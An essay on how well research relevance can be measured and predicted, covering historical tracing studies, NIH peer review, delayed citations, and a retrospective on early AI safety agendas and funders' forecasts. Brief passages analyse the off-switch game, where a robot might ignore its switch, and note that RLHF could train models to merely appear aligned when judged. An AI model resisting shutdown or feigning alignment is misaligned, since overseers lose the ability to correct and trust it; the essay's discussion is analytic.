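Research can be widely used, be widely cited, or make a difference to what happens later, and it can do one of these without the others. Electrical engineers use Ohm's law constantly without citing Ohm. A paper can collect thousands of citations for a method that a rival laboratory would have published a month later, in which case the paper made little difference. Funders care most about the difference research makes, which is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

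### Tracing successes back to their origins

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what it got for its research spending. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of the department's scientists and engineers studied the history of 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and two sea mines. The teams compared most of these with their predecessors, looked for knowledge the predecessors had not used, and traced it through interviews to whoever had the original idea. They counted each new idea, together with the first work to test it, as one event.

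The teams documented 710 events, and over 90 per cent were applied research or technology. Of the scientific events, 98 per cent came from scientists who had a practical problem in mind. In a 1967 summary of the project in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson put undirected science (research done only to extend knowledge) at 0.3 per cent of all events, or about two of the 710.

The National Science Foundation, which funds that kind of research, did not welcome this and commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. About 70 per cent of the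 events behind them were research with no application in view, 20 per cent were research towards a practical goal, and 10 per cent were development. The history of ferrites, for example, began with crystal chemistry in 1895, decades before the first commercial computers.

Comroe and Dripps (1976), in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, asked physicians to vote for the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease and took the top ten, which included open-heart surgery. They went through some 4,000 papers and picked out 529 that they considered essential to those advances. Of these, 41 per cent reported research whose goal was unrelated to the later treatment. About 62 per cent reported basic research, some of which had a medical purpose.

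| Study | Sample | How far back it looked | Share of undirected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 710 events behind 20 military systems | To 1945, or about 20 years | 0.3% |
| TRACES | Events behind five innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 529 papers behind ten medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% |

### How the time window changes the answer

Much of the contradiction comes from how far back each study went, which can change the result even when everyone counts correctly. Suppose an innovation depends on 100 pieces of research, of which 70 were undirected and 30 had a practical goal. Undirected work tends to come first, so suppose only seven of the 70 took place in the last 20 years, compared with 27 of the 30. Someone who traces the whole history finds that 70 per cent of the research was undirected. Someone who goes back only 20 years finds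 7 ÷ 34, or 21 per cent. If the last ten years contain one undirected project and 20 practical ones, someone who goes back only ten years finds less than 5 per cent.

The real figures fit this pattern. In TRACES, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight's teams found that basic research on a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. The teams counted only work done after 1945, so most undirected research had barely had time to qualify. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admitted this and warned that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from the project about the long-term value of undirected research.

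Hindsight excluded older science in a second way, by looking only for what a weapon had and its predecessor lacked. Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations didn't count, because both generations of missile relied on them. The engineers had learned them at university or looked them up in handbooks. The project's director thought undirected research pays off mainly in this way, and doubted that people who knew no quantum theory could have invented the transistor while looking for a smaller amplifier.

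The window explains only part of the difference, since even the ten-year count in the example gives a much higher share than 0.3 per cent. The studies also chose different subjects. A new missile mostly improves on an old one, whereas the first video recorder had no close predecessor. The definitions probably mattered too. TRACES could count research as undirected if the researchers had no specific application in mind, even if they worked in a practical field, and Hindsight's definition of an event favoured ideas that led to engineering. Each agency's result supported its own kind of spending.

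All these percentages also count every event equally. Hindsight's teams found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally new way to do something, the thermal battery and the transistor with its relatives. The transistor changed nearly every weapon that came after it, but it counts about as much as a better way to plate metal. If a few discoveries account for most of the benefit, the share of events that were basic research is a poor measure of what basic research is worth.

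Hindsight's results were at least repeatable under its own rules. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and although one examined almost 40 per cent more events, its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's. But when Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *Basic Research and Health*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's approach on the care of newborn babies, they concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Using citations instead, they found that between 2 and 21 per cent of the research behind advances in that field was basic. Comroe and Dripps's figure of 41 per cent therefore depends a good deal on their own judgement, and both already believed in basic research.

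### Why a successful history is a poor guide to the next grant

All three studies started from successful innovations and estimated how much of the research behind them was basic. Even if every figure is right, this is of limited use to funders, who need to know how much of the basic research they could fund now will lead to something useful.

None of the studies counted the projects that led nowhere, so they don't show whether undirected or practical projects were more likely to contribute to an innovation. Suppose that 70 undirected projects and 30 practical ones contributed. If scientists had carried out 10,000 undirected projects and 1,000 practical ones, 0.7 per cent of the undirected projects would have contributed, compared with 3 per cent of the practical ones. Each undirected project would have been less likely to contribute, even though most of the contributing projects were undirected.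 If scientists had carried out only 1,000 of each, 7 per cent of the undirected projects would have contributed, compared with the same 3 per cent of the practical ones.

Failure is also hard to define. The American air force's Navaho missile never entered service, yet Hindsight's teams found that it was one of the most productive sources of technology for other weapons. Someone judging Navaho in the year it was cancelled would have called it a waste. An AI safety programme that misses its stated goal could likewise leave behind a useful tool or trained people. But this is an easy excuse for any failure, so it needs evidence from the kind of tracing that Hindsight's teams did.

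Hindsight contains some evidence about how well engineers can predict what research a project will need. The military began developing at least three systems, including the Lance missile, after engineers had assured it that all the necessary knowledge existed. About 41 per cent of the new ideas that went into Lance came after that point. The engineers knew exactly what they wanted to build but still misjudged what they would have to find out first, usually because they had extrapolated too confidently from earlier systems. Predicting which basic research will matter to a system that nobody has designed yet must be harder.

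Other scientists were often no better at recognising good work. Hindsight's teams examined some important contributions from people outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case, colleagues had known about the idea and disagreed sharply about its merit, and the scientist had to leave the group and find new funding. At least four such ideas later became the dominant technology in their area. These examples show why it matters whether a rejected scientist can apply elsewhere, but they can't show how often experts are wrong, because nobody collected the rejected ideas that went on to fail.

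### Do reviewers' scores predict results?

Grant agencies make thousands of predictions every year, so their records allow a better test. At the NIH, panels of scientists score each proposal, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared these scores with the outcomes of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

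Better scores went with better results. When a funded grant had a score one standard deviation worse, it led on average to:

- 7 per cent fewer publications
- 15 per cent fewer citations
- 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications
- 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work.

These figures account for the applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage and university. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals, not just rewarded people with good records.

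A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants whose scores put them in the best 20 per cent of proposals. Within that group, the scores poorly distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. They considered this the range that matters because the NIH often funds only about one proposal in ten and so must choose among proposals that reviewers already like.

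Both results can be right, partly because the two papers cover different ranges of proposals. It is easier to tell a proposal in the best 5 per cent from one in the worst half than to tell one at the third percentile from one at the ninth. Similarly, height helps enormously at basketball in the general population, but it is a weak guide to which professional is the best player, because almost all professionals are tall.

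The second reason is that an average difference can be real and still be of little use for a single decision. Suppose that grants with the same score commonly differ in citations by a factor of about three, so that the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.1. A drop of 15 per cent changes that logarithm by 0.16. If citations follow a bell curve on this scale, the chance that the better-scored of two grants gets more citations is

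Φ(0.16 ÷ (1.1 × √2)) = 54 per cent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than tossing a coin, although the two scores are a full standard deviation apart. If the NIH compares the typical results of 100 better-scored grants with those of 100 worse-scored ones, the better-scored group comes out ahead about 85 per cent of the time. With 1,000 in each group it almost always does. The factor of three is an assumption, but any large variation between grants has the same effect.

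So an agency that funds thousands of projects gains from following its reviewers' scores, but a small foundation choosing between two good proposals should give little weight to the difference in their scores. Neither paper can show how well reviewers reject bad proposals, because they have no results for research the NIH did not fund. Both also measure relevance mainly by citations. A famous laboratory may be cited partly because it is famous, and citations over five or ten years are weak evidence of whether anyone will need the work in 30 years.

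### New ideas get lower scores

Reviewers who rank familiar research well could still be bad at judging unfamiliar research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a real grant competition for medical research at a leading university and randomly assigned 142 expert reviewers to 150 proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. Random assignment matters because reviewers usually get proposals from their own area, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their expertise from the quality of the proposals.

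The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject terms, drawn from the standard set for medical papers, had never appeared together in the published literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

The experiment measured scores, not what the research later achieved, so it does not prove that the reviewers were wrong. Most highly novel ideas probably fail. Giving them lower scores is a mistake only if the penalty is larger than the extra risk justifies, or if it penalizes risk for a funder that can afford many failures. The researchers did conclude, however, that the pattern looked like a bias in how people evaluate new ideas rather than random error or self-interest.

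The result also complicates the usual advice to ask specialists. A theorist who reviews a proposal in agent foundations will notice gaps that a general machine-learning researcher would miss, and may score it lower as a result. If a funder sends theoretical proposals to specialists and experimental ones to non-specialists, the two sets of scores are not comparable. It would be better to have the same mix of specialists and non-specialists review both kinds of proposal.

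### Papers that wait for decades

Some research looks irrelevant for so long that no ordinary evaluation could recognize its importance. Information scientists call such papers sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched for them among about 22 million papers covering more than a century in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*.

Earlier searches had relied on arbitrary cut-offs, such as fewer than two citations a year for ten years. Ke and colleagues instead drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line in between:

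B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) ÷ max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. If a paper's yearly citations rise by one each year, it stays on the line and B is zero. If it has no citations for its first ten years and then gets ten in year 10, the line rises from 0 to 9 over the years without citations, and B is the sum of those heights, 45. A paper that has no citations for 50 years and then gets 50 in year 50 has a B of 1,225.

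The researchers found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Scores ranged continuously from papers recognised after a short delay to those recognised after most of a century, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree and not a rare accident. Recognition often came from another discipline. Karl Pearson's 1901 article on fitting lines and planes to points is the origin of principal component analysis, now a standard way to simplify large datasets. It drew few direct citations until about a hundred years later, when many fields had such datasets and computers to analyse them.

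Papers that become widely cited only after decades don't show that neglected research is usually undervalued. Far more papers are never cited much at all, and few people write about them. The number of papers published each year has also grown enormously, which makes late citations easier to collect than early ones. Citations can also pick up long after an idea comes into use. Scientists had taught and applied principal components for decades before citations to Pearson's paper picked up, so the paper was relevant in the second sense used earlier well before it was relevant in the first.

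The study does show that a funder who checks citations after five years will miss some of its best grants. This problem is worse for research whose use depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. AI safety has much work of this kind, including some on systems more capable than any that researchers can study today.

### Can AI systems forecast better?

Language models are trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read, so several groups have tested whether the models can predict results. In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2025), Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a recent abstract, the original and one with altered findings. The models picked the original 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent.

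*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to a grant decision, which was to judge which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Human experts were right 49 per cent of the time on ideas about language processing, no better than chance. A model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64 per cent of the time on those ideas, and 77 per cent on the full test, which covered more areas. It was right about 64 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. Newer models are much more capable, so AI systems can probably now do at least as well as the trained model did.

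A funder could use a forecaster that is right 64 per cent of the time to decide which of many cheap experiments to run first. But both tests covered only predictions of how an experiment would turn out, with an answer available within months. They didn't measure whether a forecaster can tell which experiments are worth doing, or which results anyone will need in 20 years. Training a model to predict that would require thousands of past cases with known long-term outcomes, and the tracing studies show how much the recorded outcomes depend on who does the counting. A model trained on citations might also favour fashionable topics, and so repeat the reviewers' bias against novelty.

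Opinions about an idea can also change once somebody tries it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers in earlier work had rated the model's ideas as more novel. After the experiments, ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the advantage disappeared. For some research, a funder may therefore learn more from a small trial than from another round of review.

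### When to follow a ranking and when to spread the money

The evidence supports using reviewers to remove weak proposals, and treating those near the top as roughly tied. Fang and Casadevall have proposed that agencies hold a lottery among the proposals that pass this review. A lottery saves reviewers' time and stops applicants from polishing proposals for a tiny gain in score. A funder can do better than a lottery if it has a clear reason to prefer one of the tied proposals, for example that nobody else works on the topic.

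Whether a funder should spread money over several approaches depends on how much each one's chance of success falls when its budget shrinks. Suppose a funder has $10 million. Approach A has a 20 per cent chance of success with all of it and 15 per cent with half, while approach B has 16 per cent with all of it and 12 per cent with half. If the two succeed or fail independently, splitting the money equally gives a 25 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.85 × 0.88), compared with 20 per cent if A gets everything. The funder should therefore split the money even if it is right to rank A above B, and the case for splitting is stronger if that ranking is unreliable.

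When research needs a minimum scale, a funder should back one approach fully rather than split the budget. If half the budget cuts A's chance of success to 5 per cent and B's to 4 per cent, splitting gives only about a 9 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Large experiments on expensive computers are more likely to need a minimum scale than theoretical work, where one person's salary can pay for a serious attempt. Concentrating funds also makes sense for a well-defined problem with quick feedback. Hindsight's teams found that research aimed at a specific piece of equipment had been especially productive, provided the researchers could try several solutions.

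Spreading money over topics helps less if one panel chooses all of them. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering drew this lesson from scientists who had to leave their colleagues to find support, and recommended several sources of funding for every field. It also noticed that work on successful ideas had typically begun within days of the idea, and suspected that researchers who have to wait for money turn to something else. It therefore wanted laboratory managers to have money they could spend without asking senior officials. Reliance on one source is a problem for AI safety, because most of its philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving. A second funder with the same advisers would add money, but an idea those advisers had misjudged would still go unfunded.

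## Which early AI safety research proved relevant, and could it have been foreseen?

Some AI safety research is now old enough to be judged against what people said about it at the start. Five lines of work began, or took their present form, between about 2014 and 2020: agent foundations, learning human values from behaviour, RLHF, debate between AI systems, and the study of circuits inside neural networks. Companies now routinely train commercial models with RLHF, and interpretability, which includes the study of circuits, has become a busy field. The other three have had much less practical use.

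Funders and reviewers wrote down what they expected from several of these lines of research before anyone knew how they would turn out. Their predictions are a fairer test of foresight than the memories of people who supported the research that succeeded. But the sample is small, and it overrepresents ideas that at least became well known.

### Logical induction

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that foundational research could already make future AI systems easier to align. Most of the questions it considered ready for work concerned "highly reliable agent designs", meaning designs for systems that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this approach one of the most ambitious and controversial in AI safety.

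One of these questions is how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, which doesn't help anyone who hasn't found the proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer called logical induction. They imagined a market in which each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the claim. Prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

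Suppose the market keeps pricing claims that a distant digit of pi is a 7 at 20 cents each, and a tenth of those digits turn out to be 7s. A trader who sells a share in every claim gains an average of 10 cents per share and can keep doing so forever. The rule forbids this, so the price has to settle at about 10 cents. Garrabrant and his colleagues derived many other features of good reasoning from the same rule. Their algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but their aim was to understand the problem.

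No AI company is known to train or test its models with logical induction. The July 2026 table of AI safety events lists almost nothing in agent foundations after 2021 except MIRI's change of strategy in 2024, although researchers still publish papers on the subject.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so some researchers wanted AI systems to work it out from what people do. If θ stands for a person's values, the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

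P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed this into cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is.

"The Off-Switch Game" examined the hope that a robot unsure of its goal would let people switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, while being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows which case is true and can stop the robot, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6. Even if the owner makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3. The robot has a reason to ignore the switch only if the owner is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

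Ryan Carey pointed out in 2017 that this depends on the robot having the right doubts. If its designers have mistakenly led it to rule out the harmful case, it expects +10 either way and gains nothing by waiting. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised the deeper problem that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help.

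Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) does not seem to have become a standard way to train leading models. However, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also infers what people want from evidence they provide, so CIRL's supporters could claim some credit for it. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) described all the main approaches of the time as instances of CIRL. This may make CIRL useful for thinking about those approaches, but it doesn't show that anyone needed CIRL to invent them.

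### Training on people's comparisons

RLHF asks people for something easier than a description of their values. They compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each example a score r such that

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the main system to get high scores.

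Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that AI systems could learn to control simulated robots and play Atari games from people's comparisons of their behaviour. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. Christiano also had a larger plan, amplification, in which people would use AI assistants to judge tasks too difficult to judge alone.

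Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the larger plan in 2018 because he thought each round of amplification would magnify any small fault in the system's goals, and the method needed far too much human labour. A simpler weakness of the basic version is that people may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one.

Language models made RLHF commercially important. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The surge in RLHF papers came afterward.

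### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate for questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides who won. Neither system has to be trustworthy, because each gains by exposing the other's errors. The person doesn't have to check the whole argument either, because the debaters can repeatedly halve the part they disagree about. If the argument has 1,000 steps, they reach a single disputed step after about ten rounds.

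In the first experiment, the judge was a small program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 per cent when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them. Irving and Amanda Askell acknowledged in 2019 that this judge had no human biases, and called for social scientists to study how people judge debates.

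Debate works only if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people answering questions about a story they had not read were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. But someone can check answers about a story against its text, which is not possible for many of the questions where debate would matter most.

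In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment group, the largest team working on the wider problem of how to supervise very capable systems. Less than a year earlier, it had promised the group a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. In 2025 Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and several colleagues sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and listed the problems researchers would have to solve first. Debate is still a research proposal with serious supporters, and developers do not commonly use it to train models.

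### Circuits inside neural networks

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began a series of articles on how image-recognition networks work inside. Alignment Newsletter summarised their three claims:

- The features to which parts of a network respond are understandable.
- The connections between those features, which the researchers called circuits, are understandable too.
- Different networks learn similar features and circuits.

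One circuit, for example, detected cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows above the wheels. Olah and his colleagues hoped such findings would add up to a science of neural networks. An obvious doubt was whether a method based on hand-picked examples would work on much larger models, especially because many neurons responded to several unrelated things.

Researchers have since found features and circuits in language models, but their explanations are incomplete. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their circuit-tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a popular method for extracting features detected harmful requests less well than a much simpler technique, and the team put less effort into the popular method. Attention to interpretability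 has grown much faster than its reliable use. The number of papers has risen steeply, and the July 2026 table shows six recent organisations that specialise in the field.

### What reviewers predicted

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research before deciding on a grant. MIRI submitted five recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the first four. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, so it presented that result in person to Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

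Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

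MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, even if it had made progress. If that was right, the reviewers' reaction was weak evidence about the quality of the work. It would be stronger evidence about whether other researchers would use the work soon, because they too would have had little time for long discussions.

Open Philanthropy soon changed its mind about how much to give, largely because a reviewer admired logical induction. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced $3.75 million over three years. But the reviewer's praise didn't settle whether the theorem would be useful to the people who build AI.

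In his own assessment, published in 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's agent research would significantly help developers build aligned AI if hardly anyone did other alignment research. He lowered this to 10 per cent because others were working on alignment. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone explain or fix a real AI system. He was about 75 per cent confident that teaching AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising, and wrote that he would find it "very surprising" if that approach did not apply to early advanced AI.

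The EA Forum author Larks reviewed the whole field every year to decide where to donate. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, Larks (2016) admired logical induction but thought developers could easily reach general AI in a way that made MIRI's plan unworkable, for example "if the answer is just to add enough layers to your neural net". A year later, in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, Larks (2017) called the RLHF paper "possibly my favourite paper of the year" and MIRI's work a long-shot bet on its particular view of the future.

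| Prediction | Made by | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations is unlikely to help if deep learning produces transformative AI by 2036 | Open Philanthropy's advisers, 2016 | Right so far, with ten years left |
| Larger neural networks could bypass MIRI's plan | Larks, 2016 | Right about how companies build AI |
| Mainstream researchers could do the machine-learning work MIRI planned | Larks, 2016 | Right |
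| Learning from human examples and feedback will apply to early advanced AI | Dewey, 2017 | Right about use, undecided about safety |
| Christiano's approach could bring safety into mainstream machine learning | Larks, 2017 | Right |
| Value learning won't by itself make AI accept being switched off | Larks, 2017 | Plausible, but CIRL has had no test in leading models |
| Mature agent research has a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly | Dewey, 2017 | Impossible to score, because the research never matured |

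This record is good on the broad question of which kind of AI to prepare for, but less impressive on individual papers. Larks's list of the most valuable work of 2016 had five entries. Only *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out research topics for mainstream researchers, is obviously connected to methods in wide use today. The other four were two MIRI papers, a paper by Leike and others on agents that model one another, and work on AI systems that people can interrupt.

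The reviewers were not neutral, either. Open Philanthropy's four advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Christiano and Amodei later co-wrote the RLHF and debate papers, and Olah led the work on circuits. They probably judged well in 2016 and also helped make their judgement correct by developing the alternatives at leading AI companies. Larks also criticised Open Philanthropy for conflicts of interest among its staff and for not comparing MIRI with any other organisation.

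Larks's own donations show why a correct prediction isn't enough to decide what to fund. Larks doubted MIRI's approach but made it one of the main recipients in both years, because almost nobody else would have done the work. Suppose agent foundations had a 10 per cent chance of mattering and a 10 per cent chance that someone else would do it anyway. Funding it would add a 9 per cent chance of a benefit (0.10 × 0.90). Funding a more promising line of research, with a 60 per cent chance of mattering and a 90 per cent chance that others would do it, would add only 6 per cent (0.60 × 0.10), so a donor with those numbers should support agent foundations.

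### Signs that might have helped

A link to the kind of AI that companies were building was the most useful sign that research would prove relevant. It correctly separated RLHF, which was designed for neural networks, from agent foundations. But the link was not always obvious at first. Larks thought Christiano's proposals had little in common with mainstream machine learning until he saw more practical papers on imitation learning. Someone who applied the test too early would have rejected the research that led to amplification and debate.

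RLHF also had encouraging early results. In its first paper it worked on existing tasks, and better than Larks had expected. Debate's first experiment was just as encouraging by its own standards, but eight years later debate is not part of standard training. A successful toy experiment shows that an idea can work in one setting, but the remaining obstacles may all come from the differences between that setting and the real system.

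Dewey gave considerable weight to outsiders' interest. He noticed that few AI researchers supported MIRI's theory of ideal agents, and correctly inferred that they would have little use for it. He found research on learning human values more promising because Russell and his students at Berkeley had taken it up, but their approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), did not become a common training method. Dewey recognised that outsiders could also overlook valuable work. He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making, and that few philosophers had noticed because it was poorly communicated.

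RLHF also benefited from a clear path to use, because developers could put the learned scores into training methods they already had. In November 2017 DeepMind offered an equally ready-to-use set of simple simulated environments for testing whether AI systems avoid side effects and tolerate interruption. Larks hoped that researchers would one day find it odd to read a machine-learning paper without such tests. By Larks's count, only one of the papers that cited the environments in the following year also used them. Circuits research, by contrast, attracted hundreds of people even though understanding how a network recognises a car led to no product or safety test in 2020.

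The authors' record is perhaps the most surprising sign that research will prove relevant. At the end of 2016, Larks was optimistic about whatever Leike would do next because of a theoretical paper about agents that reason about one another. The next year, Leike co-wrote the RLHF paper. His ability carried over to a different subject, and a funder who judged only the topic would have missed this. MIRI is the counterexample. Dewey raised his estimate of its agenda because its staff had been right about AI risk so early, but noticing the problem didn't guarantee that they had a good way to solve it.

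### Does use show that research reduced risk?

Companies adopted RLHF because it made their models more useful. It also lets them train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes the models safer. But people pay for chatbots whose answers they like, and that revenue funds more capable models. Larks warned in 2017 that research that makes systems safer in narrow ways, without addressing the larger problems, probably speeds up the arrival of unsafe human-level AI.

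RLHF could also make some risks harder to see. A model that learns to behave well whenever people are judging it may have the goals they want, or may only have learned to appear to. Defenders can fairly reply that companies would have found another way to make models helpful, and that researchers need experience with human feedback before they can improve it. How much good RLHF has done therefore depends on what would have replaced it, which nobody can infer from the number of papers or users.

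A more direct test would compare models trained with and without RLHF, with abilities as similar as possible, on safety failures such as deceiving an overseer. Even this test wouldn't measure RLHF's effect on investment. We can most safely conclude that Dewey and Larks were right that developers would use this kind of research, but we don't yet know whether it has made AI less dangerous overall.

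### Does disuse show that research was worthless?

Supporters of agent foundations say critics are judging it too soon. MIRI's agenda was about systems much more capable than people, which it thought might be decades away. Developers may have no chance to correct such a system once it is running. If they don't understand how it should reason, they are likely to make mistakes, and mistakes that look small could be very hard to undo. In his reply to Dewey, Nate Soares of MIRI compared such mistakes to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text. That decision still causes security flaws.

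Soares expected most flawed designs not to work, or to fail so obviously that nobody would release them, and he did not claim that developers need a perfect proof of safety. He thought a general understanding of reasoning would help with many kinds of failure, including some that MIRI could already predict. He also thought this understanding would be difficult to add late in development, when designers would otherwise rely on guesswork. He pointed to the theories of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, which became useful to engineers in ways that no single application would have suggested. Others add that even if developers use none of its equations, the work could help by making them less confused about what they are building.

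Another argument for MIRI's work is that it added diversity to the field's assumptions. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of Dewey's assessment, cites the view that a field should cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions nobody else was exploring. If all safety researchers assume that today's methods will lead to advanced AI and they are wrong, nobody will be ready.

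How much low use should count against agent foundations depends on when its supporters expected it to help. Suppose two people both start with Dewey's 10 per cent. The first thinks that useful work of this kind would have had only a 20 per cent chance of showing its value by 2026. After seeing no use, that person should lower the estimate only slightly:

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8 per cent

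A critic who thinks useful work would have had an 80 per cent chance of showing its value by now should lower their confidence that the work is useful to about 2 per cent. The same ten years of evidence can leave a supporter's view almost unchanged, without either of them making a mistake.

A weakness of this defence is that if no present evidence could count against the research, supporters also have no present evidence that it is on the right track. Dewey suggested a reasonable compromise when he looked for older theories of ideal reasoning that had helped explain or fix existing systems. Agent foundations would deserve much more confidence if researchers used it to predict a specific failure in a real model and an experiment then confirmed the prediction. Advanced AI also looks increasingly likely to descend from today's neural networks, and much of Dewey's hope for the research depended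 on the possibility that it wouldn't.

### A checklist for a new agenda

The record suggests six questions to ask before funding or joining a new line of research:

1. What kind of AI must companies build for this work to matter, and how likely is that?
2. What result within two years would persuade its supporters to stop?
3. Have capable outsiders understood the work, and do they want to use it?
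4. If it succeeds, what will a developer do differently?
5. What have these researchers achieved before, including on other subjects?
6. Would someone else do it anyway, and would wide use reduce risk or mainly sell more AI?

The last question is about the value of funding the work, so even a promising agenda can do badly on it. A weak answer to the third or fourth question should not by itself rule out theory about distant systems, but the second question matters more for such theory because there is less other evidence.

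Such a list deserves little confidence, because it is easy to find patterns in five cases after the fact. If someone tried 20 worthless signs, each no better than a coin toss, on five lines of research with known outcomes, the chance that at least one would fit all five perfectly is 1 − (31/32)^20, or 47 per cent, and none of the signs here fits perfectly.

Good answers to all six questions might justify doubling the odds one gives an agenda, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. That is enough to choose between otherwise similar proposals, but not to stop funding everything else. Funders could do better by following Dewey and writing down a probability for each agenda they consider, along with the date by which they expect to know the outcome.

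## Does the answer change once AI systems do research?

Until recently, funders could get research done only by paying people to do it. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now read papers, write code and run experiments. A funder can therefore get some research done by paying for computing power, without finding or training anyone.

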